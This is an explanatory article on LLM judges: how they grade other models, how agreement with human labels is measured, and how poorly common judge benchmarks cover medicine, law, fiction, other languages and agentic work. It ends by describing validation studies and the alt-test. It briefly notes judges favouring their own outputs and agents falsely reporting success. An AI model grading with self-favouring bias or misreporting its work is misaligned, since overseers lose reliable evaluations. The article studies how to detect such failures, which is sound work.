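# Coverage gaps in LLM judge benchmarks: creative writing, medicine, law, multilingual settings and agentic tasks

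## How LLM judges work and how they are tested

Large language models (LLMs) are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM judge is an LLM that grades the output of another system, usually another LLM. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on leaderboards, filter training data and produce the reward signal that guides a model's training. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words an output shares with a reference text, so they are of little use when a good answer can take many forms.

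A wrong verdict from a judge leads to a wrong conclusion about the model it graded, so researchers test the judges too. They compare a judge's verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts on the same outputs from a source they trust more, such as a person, a program or an answer key. Most of these tests consist of short English answers to general, maths, coding and safety questions, so they don't show whether the same judge can grade a short story, a reply to a patient, a legal memo, an answer in Swahili or a software agent's work on a long task.

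### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic case as ŷ = J(x, C). The judge J takes the item under evaluation, x, and its context, C (the user's question, the grading instructions and perhaps a reference answer), and returns a verdict, ŷ, which may be a score, a preference or a written critique. Because this kind of judge receives only x and C, it cannot open a file, run code or look up a drug dose, and its verdict is a guess when the right one depends on any of these.

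In pairwise judging, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4 two answers to a question about business etiquette in Japan and asked it to choose A, B or a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single output. It might give a travel post about Hawaii 7 out of 10, for example. Rubric judging splits the verdict into written criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had judges check chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis against seven yes-or-no criteria, including whether the reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the person to help.

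Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of systems grows, since 10 systems make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Pointwise judging avoids this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it can miss small differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes. In either format, adding a reference answer to the prompt can greatly reduce errors. On ten maths questions, each judged with the candidate answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. When the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the candidates, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but was misled by the wrong answers in the prompt.

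Reward models are closely related to LLM judges. Developers train them to score outputs, mostly for use in training other models. A reward model scores each output separately, but researchers can test it on the same pairs as a pairwise judge by counting the higher-scoring output as the winner.

### Benchmarks that use a judge and benchmarks that test one

People use "benchmark" for two different things here. One is a test that uses a judge to score models, such as AlpacaEval. The model under test answers 805 instructions, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the model's win rate goes on a leaderboard. Arena-Hard works the same way with 500 harder prompts. Both rely on the judge's comparisons to score the model, without testing whether the judge is competent.

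A judge benchmark, such as JudgeBench or RewardBench, scores a judge on existing outputs that each have a reference label. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the set of prompts, which it calls a "benchmark", from the labelled set for checking judges, which it calls a "golden set". MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, causes much of the confusion between the two because it serves both purposes: developers use a GPT-4 judge to score chatbots on its questions, and researchers use the human votes released with it to test other judges.

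A judge can also rank models much as people do but agree poorly with them on single items. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) separates global measures, which compare the judge's ranking of whole models with the human ranking, from local ones, which compare its judgments with people's on each item. In its English test, DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ranking (with a wide interval, 0.47 to 0.92), but its agreement with people on single comparisons was only a little better than chance. Errors on single items can average out in a ranking, but not when someone uses the judge to decide whether a particular answer may go to a patient.

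### Where reference labels come from

The most reliable label is a known answer, as in a maths problem with one solution. Such labels can test whether a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, but not whether it can assess clarity or tone, and most professional questions have no answer key. *JudgeBench* (2024) uses known answers, and at its release a judge built on GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Newer judges have scored much higher. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which excluded ties, measured 66.7% for GPT-4o and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark.

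A program can also label work on tasks that have many correct answers. Code that passes the tests is labeled correct however it was written, and a database query can show whether an agent changed a record. The label is only as good as the check, and code can pass every test and still be unsafe or unreadable. Zheng and colleagues thought it extremely challenging to write such a program for open-ended chat questions.

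Experts can judge things no program can check, such as whether advice to a patient is safe. But experts disagree, and a single expert's label doesn't show how often others would have chosen a different one. Studies therefore collect several expert verdicts per item and compare the LLM judge with the consensus, as the psychosis study did. When the experts split evenly, the consensus label is set by convention and should not be treated as ground truth.

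Reader preference, a vote for the answer someone liked better, is the cheapest label to collect in bulk. It is the right label if the aim is to please readers, but it cannot establish that an answer is correct, because readers often have no way to check. A judge could also match many of these votes without understanding the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. The voters may still have cared about content, since better answers are often also longer and tidier.

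A judge's good result on one kind of label is weak evidence that it will do well on another. In a test of 21 judges by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels are preference votes, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they are known answers. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences move a judge several places. The rest is probably real, because Llama's JudgeBench score of 66.4% was about 30 points below the leader's.

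### Measuring agreement

Accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that match the reference labels. Precision and recall are calculated for one class of output, such as unsafe outputs. Precision is the share of outputs flagged as unsafe that actually are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags. Each unsafe output the judge misses is a false pass, so low recall on unsafe outputs means many false passes.

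These measures can rank the same judges differently. Collot and colleagues give an example in which 83 of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless outputs. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and precision (41% against 32%), but it misses 36 violations, while A misses 20. A judge that never flagged anything would be almost 92% accurate. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's recall on violations and its recall on harmless outputs. On this measure, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.75.

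Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Suppose a judge and a person each pass or fail 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each passes half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. If each passes 90%, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

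| | Both raters pass 50% | Both raters pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Only the judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the person passes | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The lower figure is fair because the judge passed five of the ten answers that the person failed in the right-hand column, compared with five of fifty in the left-hand column. Similarly, in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLMs labelled the same material, and in one category nearly every label was "False". Percentage agreement was therefore high, but kappa was low because the models did not agree on which few items were "True". The paper mentions 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement between human annotators, and notes that many texts set it at 0.80.

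When one label is very rare, kappa can be very low even though the raters agree almost everywhere. For that reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, however, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it would give 0.80 to both columns of the table and hide the five false passes out of ten. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for a different reason, arguing that a correction for chance is irrelevant where the truth is known. In their example, kappa would in fact pick judge B, by 0.42 to 0.38. It is safest to publish the four counts, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

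A judge's kappa also needs to be compared with a human baseline, which is the agreement among qualified people on the same items. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) uses LLM judges to score models and checks those judges against five experts. The judge matched the experts' combined label on whether a submission was valid in 92% of checks, with a kappa of 0.82. The experts' kappa with one another was 0.87, so the judge's result is strong. The alt-test makes this kind of comparison a formal statistical test.

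### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

LLM judges became popular with the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, maths, coding and the humanities, and collected answers from six models. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 agreed with these people 85% of the time, and they agreed with each other 81% of the time. People mostly remember the summary figure that Zheng and colleagues gave, which was over 80% agreement, the same level as between humans.

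It includes only the votes in which neither side declared a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 still looks about as good as another person, but both rates are much lower than when ties are excluded. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy.

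The MT-Bench agreement figure does not hold even for chat once the easy comparisons are removed. Lushtaku and colleagues tested ten judge set-ups on recent English votes from LMArena, a public site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. They kept only the 20 models with the most votes, which are strong and close in quality. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, ranged from 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers labelled 200 comparisons themselves, their own kappa with the votes was only 0.2, so much of the disagreement comes from the votes, which are noisy and personal. Newer judges have not raised the MT-Bench figure either. The 21 judges tested by Norman and colleagues, some of them from 2026, agreed with MT-Bench votes 79% to 85% of the time, with kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The percentages leave out ties and the kappas include them, so chance explains only part of the gap. Judges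 that improved by 30 points on tests with known answers still agree with the MT-Bench votes about as often as GPT-4 did, which suggests that the labels are what limits agreement.

There is even less reason to apply the MT-Bench figure to medicine, law or fiction. The voters were graduate students choosing which short English chat answers they preferred, so their votes do not show how often the judge agrees with clinicians about clinical answers, which is what a hospital needs to know. Reading the judge's explanations will not settle this either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM output tends to look coherent and plausible even when it is wrong, and that a model's weakness at a task may make it a weak judge of that task. When Zheng and colleagues showed their voters a GPT-4 verdict that contradicted their own, the voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing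 to switch in 34%. GPT-4 may have been right in those cases or merely persuasive, and the votes do not show which.

### Three standard biases

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time when two similar answers were swapped. Among the 21 newer judges, the deviation from an even split between positions ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Swapping the order exposes this bias but repeating the test does not, since Qwen 3 8B, the judge with the largest deviation, was also the most consistent from one run to the next.

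Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding reworded copies of the lists already in them. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. More recently, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for every judge, though they tested only one pairwise prompt and only on MT-Bench.

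Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating this justified preference from bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the rank a model gives its own medical answer with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found the bias on coding and health tasks when judges used rubrics and the outputs compared were equally familiar to them, although it was slight on the health task.

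Tests for position and length bias change something that should not matter and check that the verdict stays the same. Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges change their verdict when they should, using small edits to scientific claims that, according to human annotators, changed whether a claim went beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

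## Checking what a judge benchmark covers

A judge's score on a benchmark is evidence of how well it grades outputs like those in the benchmark. A hospital that wants a judge to grade replies to patients therefore needs to know whether the benchmark contains such replies. Category labels are a poor guide, so someone has to read the items.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability being tested. They found weaknesses in almost every benchmark, and they recommend that benchmark builders state which aspects of the ability they leave out, choose items that represent the whole task, and document what they took from older datasets. The review covers LLM benchmarks in general, but its advice applies equally to judge benchmarks, and someone choosing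 a judge can check a finished benchmark for the same points.

### What to record

Five facts are enough for a first audit.

1. Subject areas. Count the items in each category, find out where the prompts came from, and read a sample. Note how the wrong outputs are wrong, since a judge that can spot an off-topic answer may still miss a wrong dose.
2. Languages. Record the language of the prompts and of the outputs, and whether people wrote the prompts in that language or translated them from English.
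3. Output length. Record the mean and the median in tokens, the pieces of words that LLMs process. In English, 100 tokens is about 75 words.
4. Source of the labels. Find out who or what produced each label, what question the label answers, and how often the labellers agreed.
5. What the judge sees. This may be text alone, or it may include files, screenshots and the results of tool calls.

The next step is to compare each answer with the planned use. Even one mismatch can make the score uninformative. For example, a good medical benchmark in English does not show whether a judge can grade medical answers in Hindi.

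### Six widely used benchmarks

MT-Bench uses the votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, but the other five benchmarks use labels meant to depend less on taste. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which pairs an output that follows the instruction with one that does not. In most pairs, the wrong output looks attractive. For example, it may be a stronger model's polished answer to a similar but different instruction.

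*RewardBench* and its successor, *RewardBench 2*, have little in common despite their names. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning, using pairs assembled from existing datasets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes about 70% of its prompts from previously unreleased real conversations, and the judge usually has to find the one correct answer among four.

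*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) and *JudgeBench* each use a single model to write both answers in a pair, so that a judge cannot succeed by recognising the better model's style. *RM-Bench* also rewrites most answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. *JudgeBench* starts from questions with known answers and keeps those that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

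The table below shows the results of the audit for all six. The categories and counts come from the original papers. The languages come from a comparison in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), and most of the lengths come from one in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark | Categories and number of items | Language | Mean output length (tokens) | Source of labels | Judge sees |
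|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 10 questions each in writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, STEM, and humanities and social science | English | 194 | Votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students | Text |
| LLMBar | 100 "natural" and 319 "adversarial" pairs, with no subject categories | English | 106 | The researchers' own check of which output follows the instruction | Text |
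| RewardBench | Chat 358, chat hard 456, safety 740, reasoning 1,431 | English | 195 | A mixture of earlier ratings, correct and buggy code, reference solutions and refusals | Text |
| RewardBench 2 | Factuality 475, precise instruction following 160, maths 183, safety 450, focus 495, ties 102 | English | 312 | Varies by category: LLM judges, programs, majority votes, rubrics and manual checks | Text |
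| RM-Bench | Chat 129, safety 441, maths 529, code 228 | English | About 400 | Unit tests, known answers and human checks | Text |
| JudgeBench | Knowledge 308, reasoning 149, maths 90, coding 73 | English | 446 | Known answers and code tests | Text |

RewardBench also has a section of about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets. More than half of these pairs compare summaries, and the section counts half as much as each of the others in the overall score. The JudgeBench counts combine 350 pairs written by GPT-4o with 270 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

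The lengths are approximate. RM-Bench is missing from the comparison by Chen, Dong and colleagues, so its figure is a weighted average of the lengths that Liu and colleagues report, which range from 25 tokens for a short safety reply to 720 for a formatted maths answer. The comparison also lists 8,108 items for RewardBench, although the four main sections contain 2,985, so its averages may describe a different selection of the data. These uncertainties hardly matter to someone who needs a judge for long documents, because even 446 tokens is less than a page of English. Most outputs are also shorter than the means suggest, with a median of 49 tokens in LLMBar and 115 in RewardBench.

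### Category labels that mislead

MT-Bench's writing category contains only ten prompts. In the paper's example, the model has to write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check whether the rewrite follows that rule. Even if the other nine prompts were all for short stories, they could not cover the range of fiction.

The reasoning category in RewardBench contains 447 maths items and 984 code items, with 164 code items for each of six programming languages. JudgeBench's reasoning pairs come from sources such as zebra puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house. Neither set involves weighing possible diagnoses or arguing from precedent. Judging medical or legal reasoning may require some of the same skills, but neither benchmark tests whether a judge can apply them in those fields.

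Coverage is harder to judge for the knowledge category of JudgeBench, because it does include law and health. Its questions come from *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 disciplines. One asks which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. The judge sees two worked answers to such a question and has to pick the one that reaches the correct option. This tests medical knowledge that a judge of clinical advice needs, but not whether the judge would notice that a reply to a patient leaves out a warning or is too hard to understand. *MMLU-Pro* excludes such tasks because its expert reviewers removed open-ended questions and any that needed an image or a table.

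JudgeBench also has only 11 law pairs written by GPT-4o and 11 written by Claude. A judge that got 8 of 11 right would score 73%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 90%. To test whether their sample was large enough, the researchers expanded the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770, and the ranking of six judges stayed the same. That supports the smaller sample for the category as a whole, but not for individual disciplines, which can differ widely. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the original questions, it scored 79% in psychology and 51% in law. The JudgeBench researchers also found that a model's overall accuracy as a judge is usually close to its accuracy at solving the same questions, so an average over 14 disciplines could easily hide a weakness in law.

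"Safety" is another label that people in medicine could misread. In RewardBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, it mostly concerns whether a chatbot should refuse a request. RM-Bench has 284 harmful prompts that the chatbot should refuse and 157 that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. Clinical safety depends more on what the chatbot says when it answers.

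The "focus" category of RewardBench 2 includes requests for writing, but its wrong answers are off-topic or unresponsive because a model wrote them for a slightly altered prompt. A judge can therefore score well without being able to tell which of two competent stories is better. For the "factuality" category, Malik and colleagues had two LLMs check each answer, kept the label when they agreed, and then spot-checked some of the results. If both LLMs share a misconception, the label will be wrong, and a judge with the same misconception will be marked correct.

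The benchmarks also overlap. RewardBench includes all 419 LLMBar pairs and 105 items from MT-Bench. RM-Bench draws its chat, code and safety prompts largely from sources RewardBench also used. Good scores on all four are therefore weaker evidence than good scores on four independent tests. An audit should trace the prompts to their origin before counting a good score on a second benchmark as confirmation.

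### Why the gaps arose

Most of these benchmarks use maths, code and exam questions, probably mainly because labelling them costs little. When a question has a known answer, a program can label any number of outputs for little more than the cost of running it. The method behind JudgeBench can turn any dataset with answers and an automatic check into pairs for testing judges, but it can't do this for legal memos because no such check exists for them.

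LLM benchmarks in general show the same pattern. Of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching to score at least some answers and 13% used human ratings. About 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers searched six machine learning and language conferences up to 2024, so benchmarks published in medical or legal journals would not appear in these figures.

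Another way to save money is to label answers as better or worse according to which model wrote them. Liu and colleagues point out that in earlier sets, the better answer often came from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model. RewardBench has 100 such pairs from GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Alpaca 7B. People still have to verify these pairs, but that is quick when the difference is so large. The method would be much less useful for professional work, where the hard cases involve two plausible answers, one of which contains a serious mistake.

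Labels from people cost far more. Mikhailov and colleagues report that their annotators averaged 12 minutes per comparison and $25 an hour. At that rate, the 2,205 comparisons in PRIMEAPE took 441 hours and cost about $11,000. This estimate covers one annotator per comparison and leaves out training, checking and the 245 comparisons that the annotators rejected. The 12 minutes included writing a reason for each of five verdicts, so a simple vote would be quicker. However, the researchers favoured instructions that need no specialist knowledge. Clinicians or lawyers paid $150 an hour, for example, would cost about $66,000 for one opinion on each comparison and nearly $200,000 for three, if the work took them as long.

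Long documents should cost even more to label, but the only price available for them is surprisingly low. Chen, Dong and colleagues paid expert annotators about $2,260 to label 640 research reports, or roughly $3.50 a report. At $25 an hour, that covers about eight and a half minutes of work, while an English report of 10,000 tokens takes about half an hour to read. Pay differs between countries, and an expert may not need to read every line to score a report. Still, it would be unwise to budget a study of clinical or legal documents at that price.

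Besides cost, another reason for the gaps is that several of these teams deliberately avoided questions on which reasonable people differ. When Zeng and colleagues found a pair in which neither output was objectively better, they changed it or threw it out. This helped them reach 94% agreement between expert annotators, far above the agreement in MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues removed 286 chat prompts that did not concern factual knowledge, and Malik and colleagues preferred tests of accuracy because preferences are subjective. These decisions were sensible for a test with clear right answers, but they also removed most of what matters in judging fiction, and they would remove a clinical question on which good doctors disagree.

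### An early attempt to widen the coverage

Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, complained that AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard had too little law, medicine and material in other languages. Both are general test sets, not judge benchmarks. AlpacaEval is mostly general chat and Arena-Hard has more coding and maths, but both are entirely in English and have few prompts on law or medicine.

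The team built a replacement with 1,573 prompts in 14 categories, including law, medicine, finance, Arabic, Thai and Hungarian. They labelled a small set of prompts by hand and trained a classifier to sort a much larger collection from public datasets. They then sampled evenly from the resulting groups and removed poor prompts. They added prompts to any category with fewer than about 90 to 100, because results in small categories were too unstable to compare models. The ten writing prompts in MT-Bench and the 22 law pairs in JudgeBench are far below that threshold.

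This improved the coverage of the prompts but left the judge largely untested. The judge was GPT-4o, and the main evidence that it worked was a correlation of 0.915 between its ranking of ten models and the ranking on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The Chatbot Arena ranking reflects general users' preferences, and the team had no expert labels for the legal or medical answers.

Raju and colleagues noticed two failures in their judge. When a prompt asked for an answer in Hungarian, the judge could prefer a detailed reply in English to a short one in Hungarian. On coding prompts, it seemed to prefer long explanations even when the code was worse. They changed the judge's instructions to discourage both. An English-only benchmark would not have revealed errors like the first, which is a good reason to test a judge on the material it will grade before relying on it.

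### What newer benchmarks have added

General-purpose benchmarks have not closed these gaps. RewardBench 2, released in 2025, still has no category for medicine, law or fiction. Most of its prompts come from real conversations, so some probably concern users' health or legal problems, but it has no separate score for these.

Specialised sets cover more, most clearly in languages. The comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues lists M-RewardBench in 23 languages, MM-Eval in 18 and MENLO in 47, as well as a Russian set and PRIMEAPE in seven languages. The range of subjects has grown less. M-RewardBench is a translation of RewardBench, so it covers maths, code and refusals in more languages. PRIMEAPE translates 20 of its English instructions, all general, into six languages. It has only 103 comparisons in French and 86 in Spanish. With 86, the margin of error on a judge's accuracy is about 10 percentage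 points either way, and the true uncertainty is larger because the comparisons all come from the same 20 instructions.

Coverage of long outputs has improved as well. LongJudgeBench, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, has outputs that average about 9,250 tokens and labels that come from experts. It includes 526 comparisons of creative writing and 180 of clinical systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier medical research. The team found that judges' reliability varied a great deal between its tasks. Another benchmark, Long-form RewardBench, has outputs of around 3,000 tokens, but Chen, Dong and colleagues object that LLM judges produced most of its labels. Agreement with those labels would mainly show that one LLM agrees with another.

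Malik and colleagues already listed a 2025 benchmark of reward models for web agents. For agents, the last item in the audit matters most, because a benchmark that shows the judge only the agent's final message cannot test whether the judge would catch a false report of success.

Most of these sets extend coverage in only one respect at a time, so few combinations are well covered. The multilingual sets with known contents consist mainly of short answers to general questions. LongJudgeBench has long outputs, but only in English and Chinese, and it has no legal category. Its clinical reviews are all in English and test only how insightful the review is. Someone who needs a judge for long legal memos in Spanish will find nothing in either comparison that matches in subject, language and length, and will have to get lawyers to label some memos.

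## Setting up a validation study for a new domain

When no benchmark resembles the work, a team needs to have people label real examples of it and compare the judge's labels with theirs. Because the order of the steps matters, the team first defines the decision that the judge will inform, then samples real outputs, chooses qualified annotators, has several of them label each output, measures how well they agree, and tests the judge last. The study can be small. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) recommends at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

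### Defining the decision and sampling the outputs

Suppose a hospital wants a judge to check a chatbot's draft replies to patients. If the judge will block unsafe replies, its recall on those replies matters most. If it will only compare two chatbots, its mistakes shouldn't favour one of them. *ProactBench* (2026) validates a GPT-5.4 judge only for comparing pass rates, and does not claim that the judge could replace a person. The hospital should also write down the result it would accept, such as missing at most 5% of unsafe replies, before anyone sees the judge's verdicts, because it is easy to justify a disappointing figure afterwards.

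The outputs should be a random sample of those the judge will grade. Only 17% of the LLM benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any random sampling. If the judge will compare several chatbots, the sample has to include replies from all of them, since a judge may grade one chatbot accurately and another too leniently.

A random sample from a good chatbot may contain very few bad replies. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), who compared LLM judges with physicians on clinical reasoning in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, advise including outputs from weaker and stronger models so that low, middle and high scores all occur. But a sample with extra bad replies doesn't show how often the judge would be right in daily use. The simplest solution is to label two sets, a random one to measure overall accuracy and one with extra bad replies to measure recall.

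The team also needs labelled replies for improving the judge's prompt, and it should keep these out of the test set, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises. Buckley and colleagues split their data by patient case so that answers about the same patient don't end up on both sides.

### Choosing annotators and collecting labels

The choice of annotators can greatly change the result. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used two existing sets of ratings of the same 1,600 news summaries, one from three experts and one from five crowdworkers. The same judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with those of the rest, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have been rating something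 different from what the experts rated. Their scores varied with the article, but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, only that the two panels are not interchangeable. Agreement among annotators shows that they are consistent, but not that they are rating what the study is meant to measure.

Each annotator should work alone, without seeing the judge's verdict, the chatbot's name or anyone else's labels. The experts in Narayanan's data rated the summaries twice, and saw one another's first scores before the second round. Their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Some of that rise may come from corrected slips, but 0.71 would still be an unfairly high baseline for a judge that worked alone. Annotators can discuss hard cases once the team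 has recorded their individual labels. The team should keep those labels even if the annotators later reach a consensus.

Calderon and colleagues prefer three annotators to two because with two there is no consensus for the judge to match. If the hospital can afford only one specialist, they suggest also recruiting less qualified people and testing whether the judge or the recruits come closer to the specialist's labels.

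### Measuring the human baseline

Experts disagree with one another, so no judge can agree with all of them, and a judge's score is better compared with the experts' own rate of agreement than with 100%. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians on 84% of a set of treatment cases, well below the 95% on which the physicians agreed with one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians on only 68% of a set of diagnostic cases, but this matched the physicians' own agreement of 67%. The result also depends on the measure. On weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, Gemini scored 0.80 on the diagnostic cases, below the physicians' 0.92.

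The nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them could explain very little of the gap between them and an LLM judge.

The comparison also has to treat the judge and the human raters alike. Many studies compare the judge with the median of all the human ratings, but compare the human raters with one another individually. This favours the judge, because a median is steadier than a single rating and so easier to agree with. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each person with the median of the other raters. It reanalyses three studies of judges for software work, and in all three the best judge scored below this human baseline.

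He and colleagues also explain why judges can seem to outperform people on the items that people dispute most. If researchers select items because the raters disagreed, those raters' agreement will be low by construction, while a judge whose ratings weren't used in the selection is not affected in this way. When He and colleagues put a person in the judge's place on disputed summaries of computer code, that person showed the same apparent advantage in rating the summaries' content.

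A judge can match the human baseline and still not be good enough. If doctors agree on only 60% of replies, a judge that does as well as another doctor may be unfit to block replies. Agreement may be low because the instructions are unclear, which the hospital can fix, or because the question has no settled answer, as is often the case when readers disagree about fiction.

### The alt-test

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, makes the comparison with people into a pass or fail. Calderon and colleagues designed it to show whether using the judge is a reasonable alternative to recruiting another annotator. It works as follows:

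1. Leave out one annotator and treat the others' labels as the reference.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the others who agree with the left-out annotator and the share who agree with the judge. For numerical scores, use the distance from the others' scores.
3. Calculate d, the share of items on which the annotator is closer to the others minus the share on which the judge is closer.
4. Choose a margin, ε (epsilon), for how much worse the judge may be in return for its lower cost. Use a one-sided t-test to check whether d is reliably below ε. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the item results (1 if the annotator is closer, −1 if the judge is, 0 for a tie).
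5. Repeat this for every annotator. Several tests give several chances of a lucky result, so apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each p-value.
6. Count a win for each annotator against whom the result is still significant. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three doctors label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. They all agree on 70 replies, and the judge's label differs from theirs on 16 of these. On the other 30, one doctor disagrees with the other two. Dr A is alone on 5 replies, Dr B on 9 and Dr C on 16, and the judge's label matches the majority on 2, 6 and 12 of these, respectively. With only two labels, the judge and the left-out doctor tie unless their labels differ and the other two doctors agree. The hospital sets ε at 0.2.

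| Doctor left out | Doctor closer | Judge closer | Tied | d | p-value | Threshold | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 2 | 82 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.027 | No |
| B | 16 | 6 | 78 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 16 | 12 | 72 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |

The judge passes the test because it wins against two of the three doctors, but a win means only that it is not worse than the doctor by more than the margin, ε. Dr B was closer to the other doctors on 16 replies, while the judge was closer on only 6. With ε at 0.15, the judge would not win against any of the doctors. On average, two doctors agree on 80% of the replies, while the judge and a doctor agree on about 71%. The judge also contradicted all three doctors 16 times, and each of these could be a case where it passed an unsafe reply.

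The result therefore depends heavily on the margin, ε. In the experiments by Calderon and colleagues, almost every LLM passed when ε was above 0.3 and almost every one failed when it was below 0.05. They suggest roughly 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because replacing an expert saves more money. This gives medicine and law the largest margin, although mistakes there can do the most harm. They accept other values if researchers justify them, and they suggest requiring more wins when the stakes are high, so a hospital would have good reason to set a smaller margin as well as require more wins.

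### What the alt-test assumes

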